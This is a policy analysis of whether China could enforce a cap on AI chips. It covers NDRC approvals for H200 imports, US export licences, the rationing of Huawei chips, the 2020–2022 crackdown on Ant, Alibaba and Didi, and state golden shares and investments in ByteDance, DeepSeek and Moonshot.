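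The data condition keeps Chinese customers' information off the chips, a rule Trivium attributes to lingering cybersecurity fears. Taken literally, it would stop ByteDance from using H200s to train a model on people's conversations with Doubao. Enforcing it would require some record of which data went into which training run. A government with such records could see when runs took place and on which machines, which would help it check a limit on training. The reporting on the H200 does not describe any inspections or software that would produce these records.

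Scarcity has made the permits valuable. At the end of October an eight-chip H200 server sold for more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of Reuters' sources. A company that could still buy 1,250 servers at the old price of around 2 million yuan would gain about 5 billion yuan, roughly $700 million. Nobody has disclosed what ByteDance and Tencent paid, so the real gain could be much smaller. Even so, companies have good reason to lobby for allotments and some reason to resell them. Reuters also reported a leak in the system, with three people saying that small numbers of H200s had entered through middlemen and indirect routes.

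### What Washington licensed

On 19 November, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under US export law to publish licensing records from the American half of the process. Nvidia and AMD, its main American competitor, had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and received approval for more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Mast wants tighter controls and presented the approvals as a scandal, but the numbers came from the Commerce Department.

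Alibaba was approved for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips sought for it, while Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD got everything they asked for, Eastland and Ford reported in Bloomberg's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Tencent's total was 150,000, Baidu's 43,000 and BYD's 4,000. The four companies' approvals add up to 272,000 chips, so other buyers hold more than two-thirds of the licensed volume. The records cover any company with a Chinese parent, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), and some of the chips may never have been meant for the mainland.

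Reports differ on how many chips Washington allowed each buyer. TechRepublic gives 100,000, and other accounts give 75,000. Alibaba's licence is for 75,000. Tencent's 150,000 is above both figures, but it covers the company and its subsidiaries, so two Tencent businesses may each have received 75,000. Tencent may instead have had separate approvals for Nvidia and AMD chips. The published records don't identify the chips, so neither explanation is confirmed.

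Until November, Beijing's limit was much tighter than the American one. Tencent could buy 150,000 chips under American rules but had received about 10,000 by August. The table below compares the main figures with ChinaTalk's estimate of roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents for the mainland, counting every H200 or AMD chip as one H100.

| Stage | Chips | Share of mainland computing power | Source |
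|---|---|---|---|
| Sales that Nvidia and AMD asked Washington to allow | 3.4 million | About 190% | Associated Press |
| Sales that Washington licensed by 11 May 2026 | 879,868 | 49% | Associated Press |
| H200s that Beijing reportedly approved in January | More than 400,000 | At least 22% | 聯合新聞網 |
| Beijing's reported ceiling in July | Fewer than 200,000 | Under 11% | Trivium China |
| Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent by August | About 20,000 | 1% | TechRepublic |

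The requests are a poor measure of need. A company that expects to get only a fraction of its order has reason to ask for more than it needs. The 950,000 chips sought for Alibaba would have had computing power equal to about half the total in mainland China. If officials set quotas in proportion to requests, they would reward the companies that exaggerate most.

The licences could help with counting, though. They name a buyer and a maximum quantity, so an American government that signed a treaty with China could compare them with Beijing's register. They can't replace delivery records, because most of the chips on the list had not reached the mainland when the committee published it.

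### Who allots Chinese chips

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese designers supplied about half of the mainland's computing power, and the NDRC's H200 approvals don't cover that half. To control domestic chips, Beijing would have to start with either the factory or the company that sells them.

Huawei designs its Ascend accelerators but depends on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a partly state-owned chip manufacturer, to produce them. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that shortages had led officials to intervene in how SMIC distributed its output and give priority to Huawei. Such intervention allocates factory capacity among chip designers and affects which AI companies get chips only indirectly. Favoring Huawei could leave less capacity for rival designers, including platforms that rely on chips they design themselves.

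SMIC would be a convenient place to apply a national cap. Officials who can tell the manufacturer whose orders to fill first can presumably also tell it to make fewer accelerators, and one such instruction would affect every buyer. In China, any yearly production limit set under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would fall mainly on SMIC. Limiting this output would be politically difficult because Beijing has spent years trying to increase it.

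DeepSeek, one of China's most celebrated AI companies, got only 8 percent of the Huawei chips it requested, according to an unconfirmed, leaked transcript. In it, founder Liang Wenfeng says he sought 200,000 chips and got 16,000. This is the best-known figure for a single buyer.

The figure does not show whether Huawei or the state made the allotment. A supplier with too few chips rations them even without an order from officials. Nvidia has told partners that they might receive only 5 to 10 percent of the RTX Pro 5500s they asked for because demand from China far exceeds planned production, and Beijing had no part in setting that range. Liang's 8 percent falls within it. Officials might still have influenced Huawei's allotment by steering chips towards state projects or companies they considered more important. Determining which explanation is right would require knowing what Huawei's other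 customers asked for and received.

The transcript's figure of 16,000 chips is far below the 160,000 or more Ascend 950DTs that DeepSeek reportedly plans to install in Inner Mongolia. Both figures could be right if the 16,000 chips were an early delivery or a different model, but the gap is a reason to be careful about relying on plans.

Whether Huawei or the state decides who gets Huawei's chips matters for a cap. If Huawei decides on commercial grounds, the government would have to build an allotment system for the domestic half of the market from scratch. It could require Huawei to report each order and wait for NDRC approval, as Lenovo's customers do with the H200. Huawei has few enough large customers that this would be manageable. If officials are already choosing among AI companies, they may have a method they could use for a cap, but they have not published one.

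### How far this is a quota

The 10,000 H200s that ByteDance and Tencent each received can fairly be called a quota, meaning one company's share of permitted purchases. Orders need the NDRC's approval, the total is reportedly capped, and companies of different sizes got the same amount. ByteDance reportedly spent more on Nvidia chips in 2025 than Tencent spent on all its capital investment that year, so an allotment based on size or need would probably have given ByteDance more. Officials may have chosen an equal first instalment because it was easy to defend, and any later instalments may differ.

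The arrangement has serious gaps as part of a national cap. The January, July and August numbers all came from anonymous sources, and each was much smaller than the one before. A foreign government could not hold Beijing to a limit Beijing had never announced. The reported ceiling also has no stated time period, so outsiders don't know whether 200,000 was the limit for 2026 or a permanent one.

The ceiling also covers only one chip model, the H200. Companies that could not get H200s could order RTX Pro 5500s or buy from Huawei, and Beijing wants them to buy from Huawei. To cap total computing power, regulators would have to count all these purchases in one unit and refuse some purchases of Chinese chips. The NDRC has shown that it can make a company wait for American chips, but it has given no sign that it would do the same for Huawei's.

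### Why approvals do not reach installed chips

Import approval lets officials refuse, reduce or delay a chip order before delivery. Once the chips arrive, the company needs nothing further from the NDRC unless it wants more. The reported rules on training and public data are the only exception, and they cover a small number of new H200s.

If Beijing accepted a ceiling of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for the mainland, the country would start about 300,000 over it, based on ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1.8 million already there. Refusing every H200 from then on would not remove any of those chips. Old chips would gradually wear out, but Huawei and other domestic suppliers would add new ones, so the total would probably keep rising. The NDRC would have even less control over smuggled chips, because it never approved their purchase.

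Officials could gain some control over old chips by requiring companies to switch them off in exchange for new ones. For every 10,000 H200s, a company might have to switch off 20,000 H100-equivalents of older hardware, equal to 20,000 H100s or more than 130,000 H20s. The company would end up with less rated computing power but newer machines. If Beijing had applied this rule to the whole July ceiling, the mainland total would have fallen by at most 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 11 percent. Inspectors would have to confirm that the old chips were off, and a company satisfied with its existing hardware could keep it and forgo the new chips.

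This leverage also depends on the NDRC having chips to offer. Nvidia no longer ships H200s, but the NDRC could still offer to admit some of the roughly 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong. New shipments might also resume. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports that Jensen Huang, a leading advocate of selling to China, has returned as Nvidia's chief executive after a brief departure. A trade-in rule for Ascend chips would not depend on Washington. Huawei might even welcome one, since many of the machines that companies switched off to qualify would be Nvidia's.

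## Informal orders and the 2020–2022 platform crackdown

Once a company has installed its chips, the NDRC has little hold over it, but other parts of the state can still put pressure on it. From November 2020, Chinese regulators made the country's largest internet companies restructure, drop profitable practices, pay heavy fines and promise money to social causes. This platform crackdown is the best available test of whether a private Chinese technology company will carry out a very costly order. An order to switch off chips would also cost ByteDance and Alibaba a great deal.

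Enforcing a cap with the same methods would be demanding. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives governments 120 days to produce a register, so officials would have to work quickly. Several agencies would have to cooperate, inspectors would need to get inside data centres, and companies would have to keep complying for years after attention had faded.

### From summons to fine

The mildest of the usual tools is the summons, or *yuetan*. Officials call in a company's executives, describe what they think is wrong and demand changes. The company then "rectifies", meaning it draws up a list of corrections, carries them out and reports back. Officials can also demand changes through guidance, without a public meeting, as when the CAC told companies in September 2025 to stop testing one of Nvidia's cards. In both cases the company usually receives no formal order it could challenge in court.

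Companies comply with informal orders because officials can punish them if they don't. When the CAC closed its case against the ride-hailing company Didi in 2022, one of its officials told journalists what enforcement measures the agency uses. The list, translated in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses* (Webster, 2022), starts with summonses, correction orders and warnings, followed by fines, suspending a business, closing a website, removing an app from the stores and punishing the people responsible. It does not include seizing equipment.

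Officials can also withhold a permission that a company needs, without giving a reason. The NDRC uses this power over H200 orders. During the crackdown, regulators used it to hold up share listings, new user registrations and video game releases.

### The halted Ant listing

In early November 2020 Ant Group, the Alibaba affiliate that runs the payment app Alipay, was two days from listing in Shanghai and Hong Kong at a valuation of about $310 billion. It would have been the largest public offering ever, according to McGregor (2020), in *China’s markets welcome homegrown tech*. Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, had recently criticised China's regulators in a speech. On Monday 2 November the central bank and three other financial regulators summoned him, Fortune (2020) reported. On Tuesday the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, and the Hong Kong listing did not go ahead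 either.

In its one-paragraph *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020), the Shanghai Stock Exchange cited the summons and a change in financial technology regulation, and concluded that Ant "may no longer meet" the conditions for listing. It relied on one article of the national rules for new listings and one article of its own rules. An informal meeting therefore had a formal legal effect within a day, although nobody had yet found that Ant had broken a law.

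Changing Ant's existing business took much longer. On 26 December the same four regulators summoned the company again and set out five demands, listed in the People's Bank of China's *PBC Deputy Governor Pan Gongsheng Answers Press Questions on Regulatory Talks*. Ant was to return to its origins in payments, get a licence for its credit-scoring business, form a financial holding company with enough capital, bring its lending and insurance into line with banking rules, and clean up its securities and fund businesses. The regulators left Ant to write the plan and timetable.

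Ant had a plan ready by 12 April 2021, when regulators summoned it for the third time. Pekingnology's *On Ant Group and 34 tech companies* (2021), an issue of a newsletter on Chinese policy, translates the official account of that meeting. Among other things, regulators required Ant to "actively reduce the balance" of Yu'ebao, a money-market fund inside Alipay that had once been the world's largest. This was the closest any of these cases came to a limit on holdings, because officials were telling a private company to shrink something it already had. But the account gives no target or deadline, and a foreign government would want both to verify a cut in chips.

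Reuters (2022) reported in June 2022 that the central bank had accepted Ant's application to form a holding company, which meant only that the bank would consider the application. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023. Shi, writing for a Beijing business school, says Ma had indirectly held more than half of Ant's shares and ended with 6.2 percent. Regulators fined Ant 7.123 billion yuan ($984 million) that July (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023), 32 months after the first summons.

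Under a chip cap, Beijing could stop new purchases about as fast as it stopped Ant's listing, because buying H200s requires permission, as the listing did. Switching off chips that companies already use is closer to Ant's restructuring, but it should not take 32 months. Chips are simpler to turn off than a lending business is to rebuild, and regulators deliberately moved slowly with Ant because hundreds of millions of people kept money there.

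The regulators also avoided taking Ant's property outright. Pan Gongsheng, the deputy governor who spoke for them, promised in December 2020 to protect property rights. They came closest to breaking that promise over data. Hong Kong Free Press cites a 2021 Financial Times report that regulators had told Alipay to give the customer data behind its lending decisions to a new, partly state-owned credit-scoring venture.

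### Alibaba's fine and the other platforms' pledges

SAMR, the competition authority, raided Alibaba on 24 December 2020 to investigate "choose one of two", a practice in which Alibaba stopped merchants on its shopping sites from also selling on rival ones. SAMR presented its charges on 6 April 2021 and published its decision four days later. It could move so quickly because Alibaba had waived its right to respond or ask for a hearing, as Wolters Kluwer's *China’s antitrust penalty for Alibaba* explains.

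Alibaba's fine was 18.228 billion yuan, or 4 percent of its domestic sales in 2019. The maximum was 10 percent, and the American chip designer Qualcomm had paid 8 percent in 2015. *Record-breaking Antitrust Fine* (2021), a briefing by the London law firm Slaughter and May, suggests that Alibaba got the lower rate by cooperating.

The case took 107 days, compared with 15 months for the Qualcomm case. That is within the draft treaty's 120 days, but SAMR was investigating one company that had decided not to contest the case. A register would have to cover many owners at once, some of whom would have smuggled chips to hide.

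According to Pekingnology's *Beijing's anti-monopoly findings on Alibaba*, which translates much of the decision, SAMR also counted Alibaba's computing power among the sources of its market strength and noted that the company was China's largest public cloud provider. A Chinese regulator has therefore already treated a private company's servers as a kind of power over others, but only to show that Alibaba dominated online retail, not to limit how many servers it owned.

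Along with the fine, SAMR sent Alibaba a letter of "administrative guidance" containing 16 requirements. According to Slaughter and May, SAMR had never issued such a letter in an antitrust case before. Most of the requirements had little to do with the offence. Alibaba had to report its mergers properly, protect personal data, train its staff in competition law and open its platforms to rivals' services. It had to submit a plan by the end of April and a compliance report every December for three years. SAMR also inspected the company and hired outside assessors, according to Li (2024). On 30 August 2024 it announced that the rectification was complete (Global Times, *Alibaba completes rectification under guidance of top market regulator*, 2024).

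Alibaba's three-year rectification is a decent model for supervising a chip quota over several years. The company writes the plan, officials approve it, and outsiders check the results. How well this worked depended on the requirement. SAMR was satisfied that Alibaba had stopped forcing merchants to choose between it and its rivals, but Alibaba did much worse on its duty to open up to those rivals. Tencent's WeChat Pay remained blocked on Alibaba's main shopping sites, and China Policy's *Alibaba completes three-year state rectification and integrates WeChat Pay* dates real progress on opening platforms to late 2023, when a weak economy was making technology companies cut back their side businesses. Alibaba obeyed a clear ban but put off a vague duty until it suited the business. A quota in H100-equivalents would be more like the ban, provided that officials stated it as a number.

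Three days after the Alibaba decision, SAMR, the CAC and the tax administration called in 34 internet companies, including ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. The regulators told the companies to check themselves for the same faults and correct them within a month, and said openly that they wanted Alibaba's case to serve as a warning. Each company also had to publish a pledge on SAMR's website that week.

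The pledges were general promises to compete fairly and protect users. Officials could reuse the format for chips by making each owner state how many accelerators it has, how many it will switch off and by what date. Unlike the unannounced ceiling on H200s, published pledges would give other governments a total to check. But some of the companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, would be new to this treatment because they did not exist in 2021.

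### Officials inside Didi

Didi listed in New York on 30 June 2021 and raised $4.4 billion. Sources told Reuters (2022) that the CAC had urged it to wait for a review of its data practices. Two days after the listing, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review and stopped Didi from registering new users. According to DigiChina's *CAC Announces ‘Cybersecurity Review’ of Ride-Hailing Giant Didi, Just After Its IPO* (2021), the rules for these reviews dealt mainly with the security of technology that organisations buy and install. A review of a company's foreign AI chips would fit that purpose better than the review of Didi's customer records did.

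The CAC then ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app, and a week after the review began it extended the order to 25 more Didi apps. It also barred other internet platforms from sending the apps traffic or offering downloads, the business magazine Caixin (2021) reported. People who already had the app could still hail rides, so the CAC had stopped Didi's growth but left its existing business running. It did this through other private companies, without touching Didi's servers. Officials enforcing a chip quota could similarly act through the companies that supply electricity, server repairs or space in data centres.

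On 16 July the Ministry of State Security and six other agencies, including the police, the tax administration and SAMR, stationed officials at Didi, according to Caixin's *Investigators Posted Inside Didi as Part of Cybersecurity Probe* (2021). The government had taken two weeks to get inspectors into a large private company. Didi was very unlikely to refuse them, since they included intelligence officers.

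After a year-long investigation, the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan on 21 July 2022 and its two top executives 1 million yuan each. The company's fine was more than 4 percent of its annual revenue, close to the 5 percent maximum under the Personal Information Protection Law, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' note *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi’s $1.2B Fines* (2022). The CAC's account of the offences lists 11.9639 million screenshots taken from users' phones and a total of 64.7 billion pieces of personal information. Investigators who can compile such an inventory could also count a company's AI chips.

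Two parts of the CAC's reasoning would be useful for a cap. It fined Didi Global Inc., the group's Cayman Islands parent, because the parent had the final say over the mainland businesses. Under the same test, a platform could not escape its quota by moving chips between subsidiaries. The CAC also cited the Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect four months after the review began, because Didi's violations were still going on. Companies also hold chips for years, so a new law could plausibly cover chips bought long before it passed.

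Didi's behaviour before the fine is a reason for caution about relying on informal orders. The CAC accused it of "feigning compliance", evading supervision and failing to make thorough changes when told to. This is the regulator's account, and it withheld the details on national security grounds. But DiDi (2022) publicly accepted the decision, and the listing itself is not in doubt. A big private company chose to raise $4.4 billion despite informal advice, and some chip owners would do the same if advice was all they had heard from Beijing.

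The CAC would not tell the public what it had found inside Didi, so Beijing may be very reluctant to let American inspectors into ByteDance's data centres. The Didi case shows that Chinese officials can get inside a private company, but a treaty partner would ask for more than that.

When the CAC announced the fine, it did not say whether Didi's 26 missing apps would return, the South China Morning Post noted. Didi could not register new users again until January 2023, a year and a half after the review began. By then it had left the New York exchange.

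### Game licences and "common prosperity"

A Chinese company needs a licence for each new video game before it can charge players for it. From late July 2021 until April 2022 the National Press and Publication Administration, which issues the licences, approved no new games, though it never announced a freeze. Tencent, the country's largest game company, kept earning money from its old games but could not add new ones. The case shows that a regulator can stop growth just by leaving applications unanswered.

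In August 2021 the same agency tried the harder task of capping use, telling game companies to let people under 18 play online only between eight and nine in the evening on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. The companies enforced these hours through log-in systems on their own servers. Officials could limit computing time in much the same way, by having the scheduling software in each data centre refuse work beyond the quota. But many teenagers got round the gaming limit by borrowing an adult's account, and a company would have far more reason to cheat on its own quota than on its customers' playing time.

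In the same month Xi Jinping gave new prominence to "common prosperity", his slogan for narrowing the gap between rich and poor. No law required companies to contribute, but Tencent pledged 50 billion yuan to the cause, on top of 50 billion it had set aside for social projects in April. Alibaba followed with 100 billion yuan, to be spent by 2025.

The pledged 200 billion yuan was more than five times the fines on Alibaba, Didi, Ant and Tencent's payment company Tenpay, which totaled about 36 billion. Companies will evidently offer a lot to get out of trouble. But the fines went to the state, while the pledged money stayed under the companies' control, and some of it went to things they might have paid for anyway, such as Alibaba's investment in new technology. If Beijing asked for voluntary cuts in computing power, companies would probably offer their oldest and slowest chips.

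The fines also look small beside 2026 AI budgets. All four together equal less than half of what ByteDance reportedly spent on Nvidia chips in 2025. A company willing to pay a fine of that size could keep its machines running. It would worry much more about a threat to remove its app or block its next purchase.

### What the crackdown cost

Project Syndicate's *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More*, an interview with a legal scholar who wrote a book on the crackdown, puts technology companies' losses in market value at more than $1 trillion. Fortune (2023) reported that Alibaba alone had lost over $600 billion since the Ant episode began, which is more than 200 times its fine. If the regulators caused even a tenth of that fall, investors' fear of what might come next cost Alibaba far more than the fine.

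How much of the damage the regulators caused is disputed. Chinese share prices also suffered from pandemic lockdowns, a property slump and rising American interest rates. Alibaba was already losing market share before anyone had investigated it. SAMR's figures show its share of online retail sales falling from 76 percent in 2015 to 62 percent in 2019. Jing Daily's *Alibaba concludes regulatory overhaul* (2024) cites later estimates of 52 percent for 2021 and 41 percent for 2023. These come from different banks and may not be comparable with SAMR's, but rivals were clearly taking Alibaba's customers throughout. A fair estimate of the damage would need to compare the platforms with similar companies that regulators had left alone.

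Ant is an easier case, because regulators directly changed what it could do. By 2025 its valuation had fallen by more than half since the halted listing, according to a summary in Caixin (2025). Shi argues that Ant's old way of arranging loans created moral hazard, meaning that it had too little to lose when borrowers failed to repay. Some of the $310 billion valuation therefore probably reflected profits that Ant could make only while others carried the risk, so the fall was not all waste.

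The startup figures are the most dramatic and perhaps the least reliable. In 2024 the Financial Times, using the Chinese database IT Juzi, reported that founders had started about 51,000 companies in 2018 and only about 1,200 in 2023. The peak came two years before the Ant listing, so the crackdown can't explain the start of the decline. Such databases also tend to add young companies late, which would make the 2023 number too low.

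Zhang told Project Syndicate that the crackdown produced "few, if any, positive outcomes". In her view it badly hurt investors' confidence, failed to bring in new competitors and left the established companies more entrenched. Alibaba did lose market share, but to JD.com and Pinduoduo, which were already large. Zhang also found that investors had moved towards "hard" technology such as semiconductors, according to the publisher's summary in HKU Law's *New book by Angela Zhang* (2024). If so, some of the money that left consumer internet companies may have helped build the chip industry that a cap would now restrain.

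Officials began easing the crackdown before they issued the last fines. In December 2022 they let Ant's consumer finance arm raise 10.5 billion yuan. When they fined Ant and Tenpay the following July, China's securities regulator said it was moving from campaign-style correction to "normalised supervision". In March 2026 mainland regulators cleared Ant to buy 50.55 percent of a Hong Kong brokerage for about $357 million, according to Caixin's *Ant Group Wins Mainland Approval for Hong Kong Brokerage Takeover* (2026). Ant had announced the deal eleven months earlier, so it still had to wait for permission after the crackdown eased.

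### Would the platforms obey a chip order?

The companies put up little resistance, which is a reason for optimism about a cap. Alibaba gave up its right to a hearing, Didi thanked the CAC for its guidance after the fine, and Ma gave up control of a company he had built. Thirty-four platforms published pledges within a week of being told to. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent would have the same reasons to accept a cap on their chips, because they all depend on apps that the CAC can remove. That threat would not work on an obscure cloud company with no public app, the kind of company most likely to hold undeclared chips.

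*High wire* (Zhang 2024) supports a gloomier reading. It describes Chinese regulation as a pyramid marked by hierarchy, volatility and fragility, and the crackdown fits that description. Pan began his account of the December 2020 summons with two meetings at which the top leadership had called for curbs on the "disorderly" expansion of capital. After that signal, one agency after another found violations to punish, and within a year the campaign had spread from lending to online shopping, ride-hailing and teenagers' video games.

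The hierarchy would help a cap, because agencies that normally compete for influence would have a strong reason to work together if Xi had signed a treaty. But a cap needs the same pressure in its fifth year as in its first month, so the volatility would hurt it. Officials could also go too far at the start. A provincial government eager to please Beijing might shut down data centres that were within their quotas, and investors might then stop funding AI companies that had done nothing wrong. A published limit with a fixed formula would reduce that risk.

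The companies' obedience also depended on how much Beijing wanted it. In 2020 the leadership thought the platforms had grown too powerful and was prepared to see them shrink. It now wants Chinese AI companies to catch up with American ones. SAMR supervised Alibaba's treatment of merchants for more than three years, which required the state to give up very little. Supervising a chip quota for that long would mean holding back an industry that Beijing is trying to build, and the companies would remind officials of this whenever the economy slowed.

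## Golden shares and state investment in AI startups

SAMR and the CAC disciplined Alibaba and Didi from outside, with fines, inspections and app bans. State bodies have also become shareholders in Chinese technology companies. If a shareholding gave officials control of a company, Beijing could cut its computing power through a board vote, without a public order. But officials designed neither golden shares nor the state's investments in AI startups to limit hardware. Golden shares cost the state almost nothing and carry special rights, mostly over content. The investments in AI startups are worth billions of dollars but mostly carry no votes.

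### How a golden share works

A golden share is a small state stake in a company, usually 1 percent, that carries rights an ordinary 1 percent shareholder would not have. Its official Chinese name is "special management share". *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024), by the corporate-data company Sayari, traces the idea to a 2013 reform proposal by Xi Jinping that would let media companies grow with private and foreign money while a government fund kept some influence through a minor holding. In 2016 the media regulator advised state groups taking these stakes to demand at least 1 percent, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times. The CAC ordered online news services to adopt the system in 2017.

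The CAC usually buys through the China Internet Investment Fund, which it set up with the finance ministry in 2017, but other state bodies can also be the buyer. Beijing's municipal broadcaster took 1 percent of the main mainland unit of Kuaishou, a short-video company, in 2022. Companies evidently care which part of the state sits on their board. Executives at the video site Bilibili wanted a Shanghai state entity as their shareholder, and Tencent wanted one from its home city, Shenzhen.

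Sayari points out that a Chinese company's registration doesn't show whether a stake is a golden share. Researchers infer it from the stake's size (1 percent), a state-owned buyer and a new director with a government background. The special rights are in the company's charter, which outsiders seldom see.

### One percent of ByteDance's domestic unit

ByteDance is the exception, because the Financial Times obtained its charter. In April 2021, the state-owned company WangTouZhongWen (Beijing) Technology paid 2 million yuan, about $309,000, for 1 percent of Beijing ByteDance Technology. Two state agencies and a CAC investment vehicle owned the buyer. ByteDance confirmed the stake to the press that August, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*.

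The state paid a nominal 2 million yuan for its share in the subsidiary, which held the licences of China's largest short-video app. The payment was exactly 1 percent of the subsidiary's registered capital, which had just been raised from 10 million yuan to 200 million. It was about a third of the price of one eight-chip H200 server on the mainland in October 2026.

The stake came with the right to nominate one of the subsidiary's three directors. The seat went to Wu Shugang, a Communist Party official who had headed the CAC division that supervises online commentary. He had one of three votes on general business, which covered strategy and investment plans, mergers, the distribution of profits, and the choice and pay of the top three executives.

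Wu's rights over content were much stronger. The company needed his approval to appoint or dismiss its editor in chief, who acts as its head censor. He could also chair a content safety committee or choose its chair. The board had to meet at least once a quarter and whenever he proposed a meeting.

### Whether such a director could order a chip cut

If the CAC had told Wu to make ByteDance switch off a fifth of its accelerators, he could have called a board meeting and proposed the cut as business strategy, but the other two directors could have outvoted him. The Irish Times describes only one decision that needed his consent, the choice of editor in chief.

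He might have had an ally in the editor in chief, Zhang Fuping. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat* listed Zhang among the subsidiary's directors at the time, and Sayari identifies Zhang as secretary of ByteDance's Party committee. If Zhang held one of the three seats, a Party instruction could have produced a majority. But that majority would have come from Party discipline, which Beijing could also use in a company where it owned no shares.

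Even a majority might not have given the state control of the chips. Beijing ByteDance Technology held the licences for Douyin and the news app Toutiao and managed publishing, news and video production. Neither Nikkei Asia nor The Irish Times mentions data centres as part of its business. ByteDance could keep its servers in a sister company where the state's director had no vote. It has also said the subsidiary has no input into its global operations, so the director would have no say over any chips in Southeast Asia and Europe. In 2022 the company renamed the subsidiary Douyin Information Service, partly to distance its overseas products from Wu.

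Beijing could design a golden share better suited to this purpose by buying 1 percent of whichever operating company owns the data centres and adapting the clause about the editor in chief. The company would then need the state director's approval to hire a new head of infrastructure or order more than 1,000 accelerators. ByteDance accepted a similar arrangement for content. The fund behind the 2021 stake already covers internet infrastructure and AI, so it would not need a new mandate.

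Like the NDRC's import approvals, such a clause would limit new purchases but not the chips a company already owns. To switch off installed chips, Beijing would need either an order from a regulator or the power to propose a cut and win the vote.

### Alibaba, Tencent and claims of a veto

The Alibaba stake has even less to do with hardware. On 4 January 2023 an entity under the CAC's fund took 1 percent of Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology, an Alibaba subsidiary. Two people involved told the Financial Times that the purpose was to tighten control of content on the video site Youku and the browser UCWeb. The subsidiary appointed a director named Zhou Mo, and the CAC has a mid-level official of the same name. The rights attached to the stake are not public, and no reporting on it concerns Alibaba's cloud business, where most of the company's accelerators would be.

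Evidence about Tencent is thinner. In January 2023 three people briefed on the matter at the company said that the state would take a stake in one of its main mainland subsidiaries, but the details were still under discussion. Sayari reports that a CAC-linked entity bought golden shares in a subsidiary called Shenzhen Yayue Technology in mid-October 2023. If that is right, Tencent did not get the Shenzhen shareholder it wanted. Sayari gives neither the size of the stake nor the rights attached to it, and its footnote for the purchase cites a November 2022 Reuters report about Kuaishou. Sayari sells access to Chinese corporate records and probably found the purchase there, so the stake itself is likely, but it is unknown what Beijing can do with it.

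Sayari also writes that golden shares can bring "outright veto power" over large technology companies. Its case studies cover Alibaba, ByteDance, Weibo and Kuaishou, but none documents a general veto. In a Reuters report cited in its footnotes, Kuaishou denied that its state shareholder had one. Kuaishou had an obvious reason to play this down, but its denial fits the ByteDance charter, which gave the state a veto over one job and a minority vote on everything else.

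### DeepSeek's founder and the state fund

DeepSeek had no outside shareholders until 2026. In April of that year its founder, Liang Wenfeng, held a beneficial interest of 84.29 percent and all the votes, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％*. In June the company raised about 51 billion yuan. Liang put in about 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion, according to 郑 (2026), *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*.

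Liang set unusual terms. Citing The Information, *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (Gordon, 2026) reports that commercial investors accepted no votes and had to hold their stakes for five years, while the state's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund bought shares directly, with votes and no lock-up. The fund paid about 980 million yuan for 0.28 percent. In August, WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of who owns Chinese AI companies, put Liang's stake at 81.6 percent and described the fund's as the only outside stake with votes.

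Liang controls the other investors' votes through limited partnerships, in which limited partners supply money and share the profits while a general partner makes the decisions. Tencent, CATL and the others are limited partners in partnerships that hold shares in DeepSeek. The general partner is a consulting company that is 99 percent owned by Liang, according to *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026).

A second round in the autumn raised a reported 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion, and the new investors' partnership now holds 17.265 percent of DeepSeek. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) calculates that this diluted Liang's own interest to about 67.42 percent. He kept control, and if votes follow registered capital, he casts about 99.8 percent of them. The state fund's 0.28 percent would have shrunk to about 0.23 percent if it bought nothing more.

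State investors, including China Mobile, China Telecom and CITIC Securities, reportedly supplied 27 percent of the second round, which would be about 28.5 billion yuan, or $4.2 billion. This gives them an indirect stake of roughly 4.7 percent in DeepSeek. China Mobile alone holds about 1.3 percent, more than five times the national fund's share, but has no vote. The state has therefore paid nearly thirty times as much for its non-voting stakes as for its voting one.

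*DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote*, a ciw.news newsletter article, claims that the national fund's vote gives the state direct governance over DeepSeek's model plans, licensing and international deals. The article cites no document for this, and a holding of 0.28 percent cannot block anything by its votes alone. The fund could have a side agreement with special rights, like those in ByteDance's charter, but nobody has reported one. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China's most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* cites a Wall Street Journal finding that the fund had at one point planned to lead the June round, before it settled for about $150 million. It is unclear whether Liang or the fund cut the figure, but a state determined to control DeepSeek would probably have ended up with a larger stake.

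### Tracing government money at Moonshot

Government stakes in the startups are easy to miss because they are often held through other investors. To find them, researchers use look-through ownership, which multiplies the percentages along a chain of shareholders. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* reports an example published by Anhui Korrun, a Chinese luggage maker. A Korrun subsidiary put 40 million yuan into a 2.9 billion yuan fund, about 1.38 percent of the total, and the fund indirectly holds 0.8265 percent of DeepSeek. Multiplying the two percentages gives Anhui Korrun 0.0114 percent of DeepSeek, although it is not on DeepSeek's shareholder register.

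WireScreen did the same for Moonshot's operating company in Beijing. The register lists thirteen direct shareholders, none of them a government body. The founder, Yang Zhilin, holds 51.8 percent. WireScreen found that eighteen government bodies indirectly hold a combined 18.1 percent through the shareholders' funds and partnerships. The national pension fund has the most, at 7.4 percent, followed by Shenzhen's finance bureau at 2.7 percent. The city government of Yangzhou has 1 percent.

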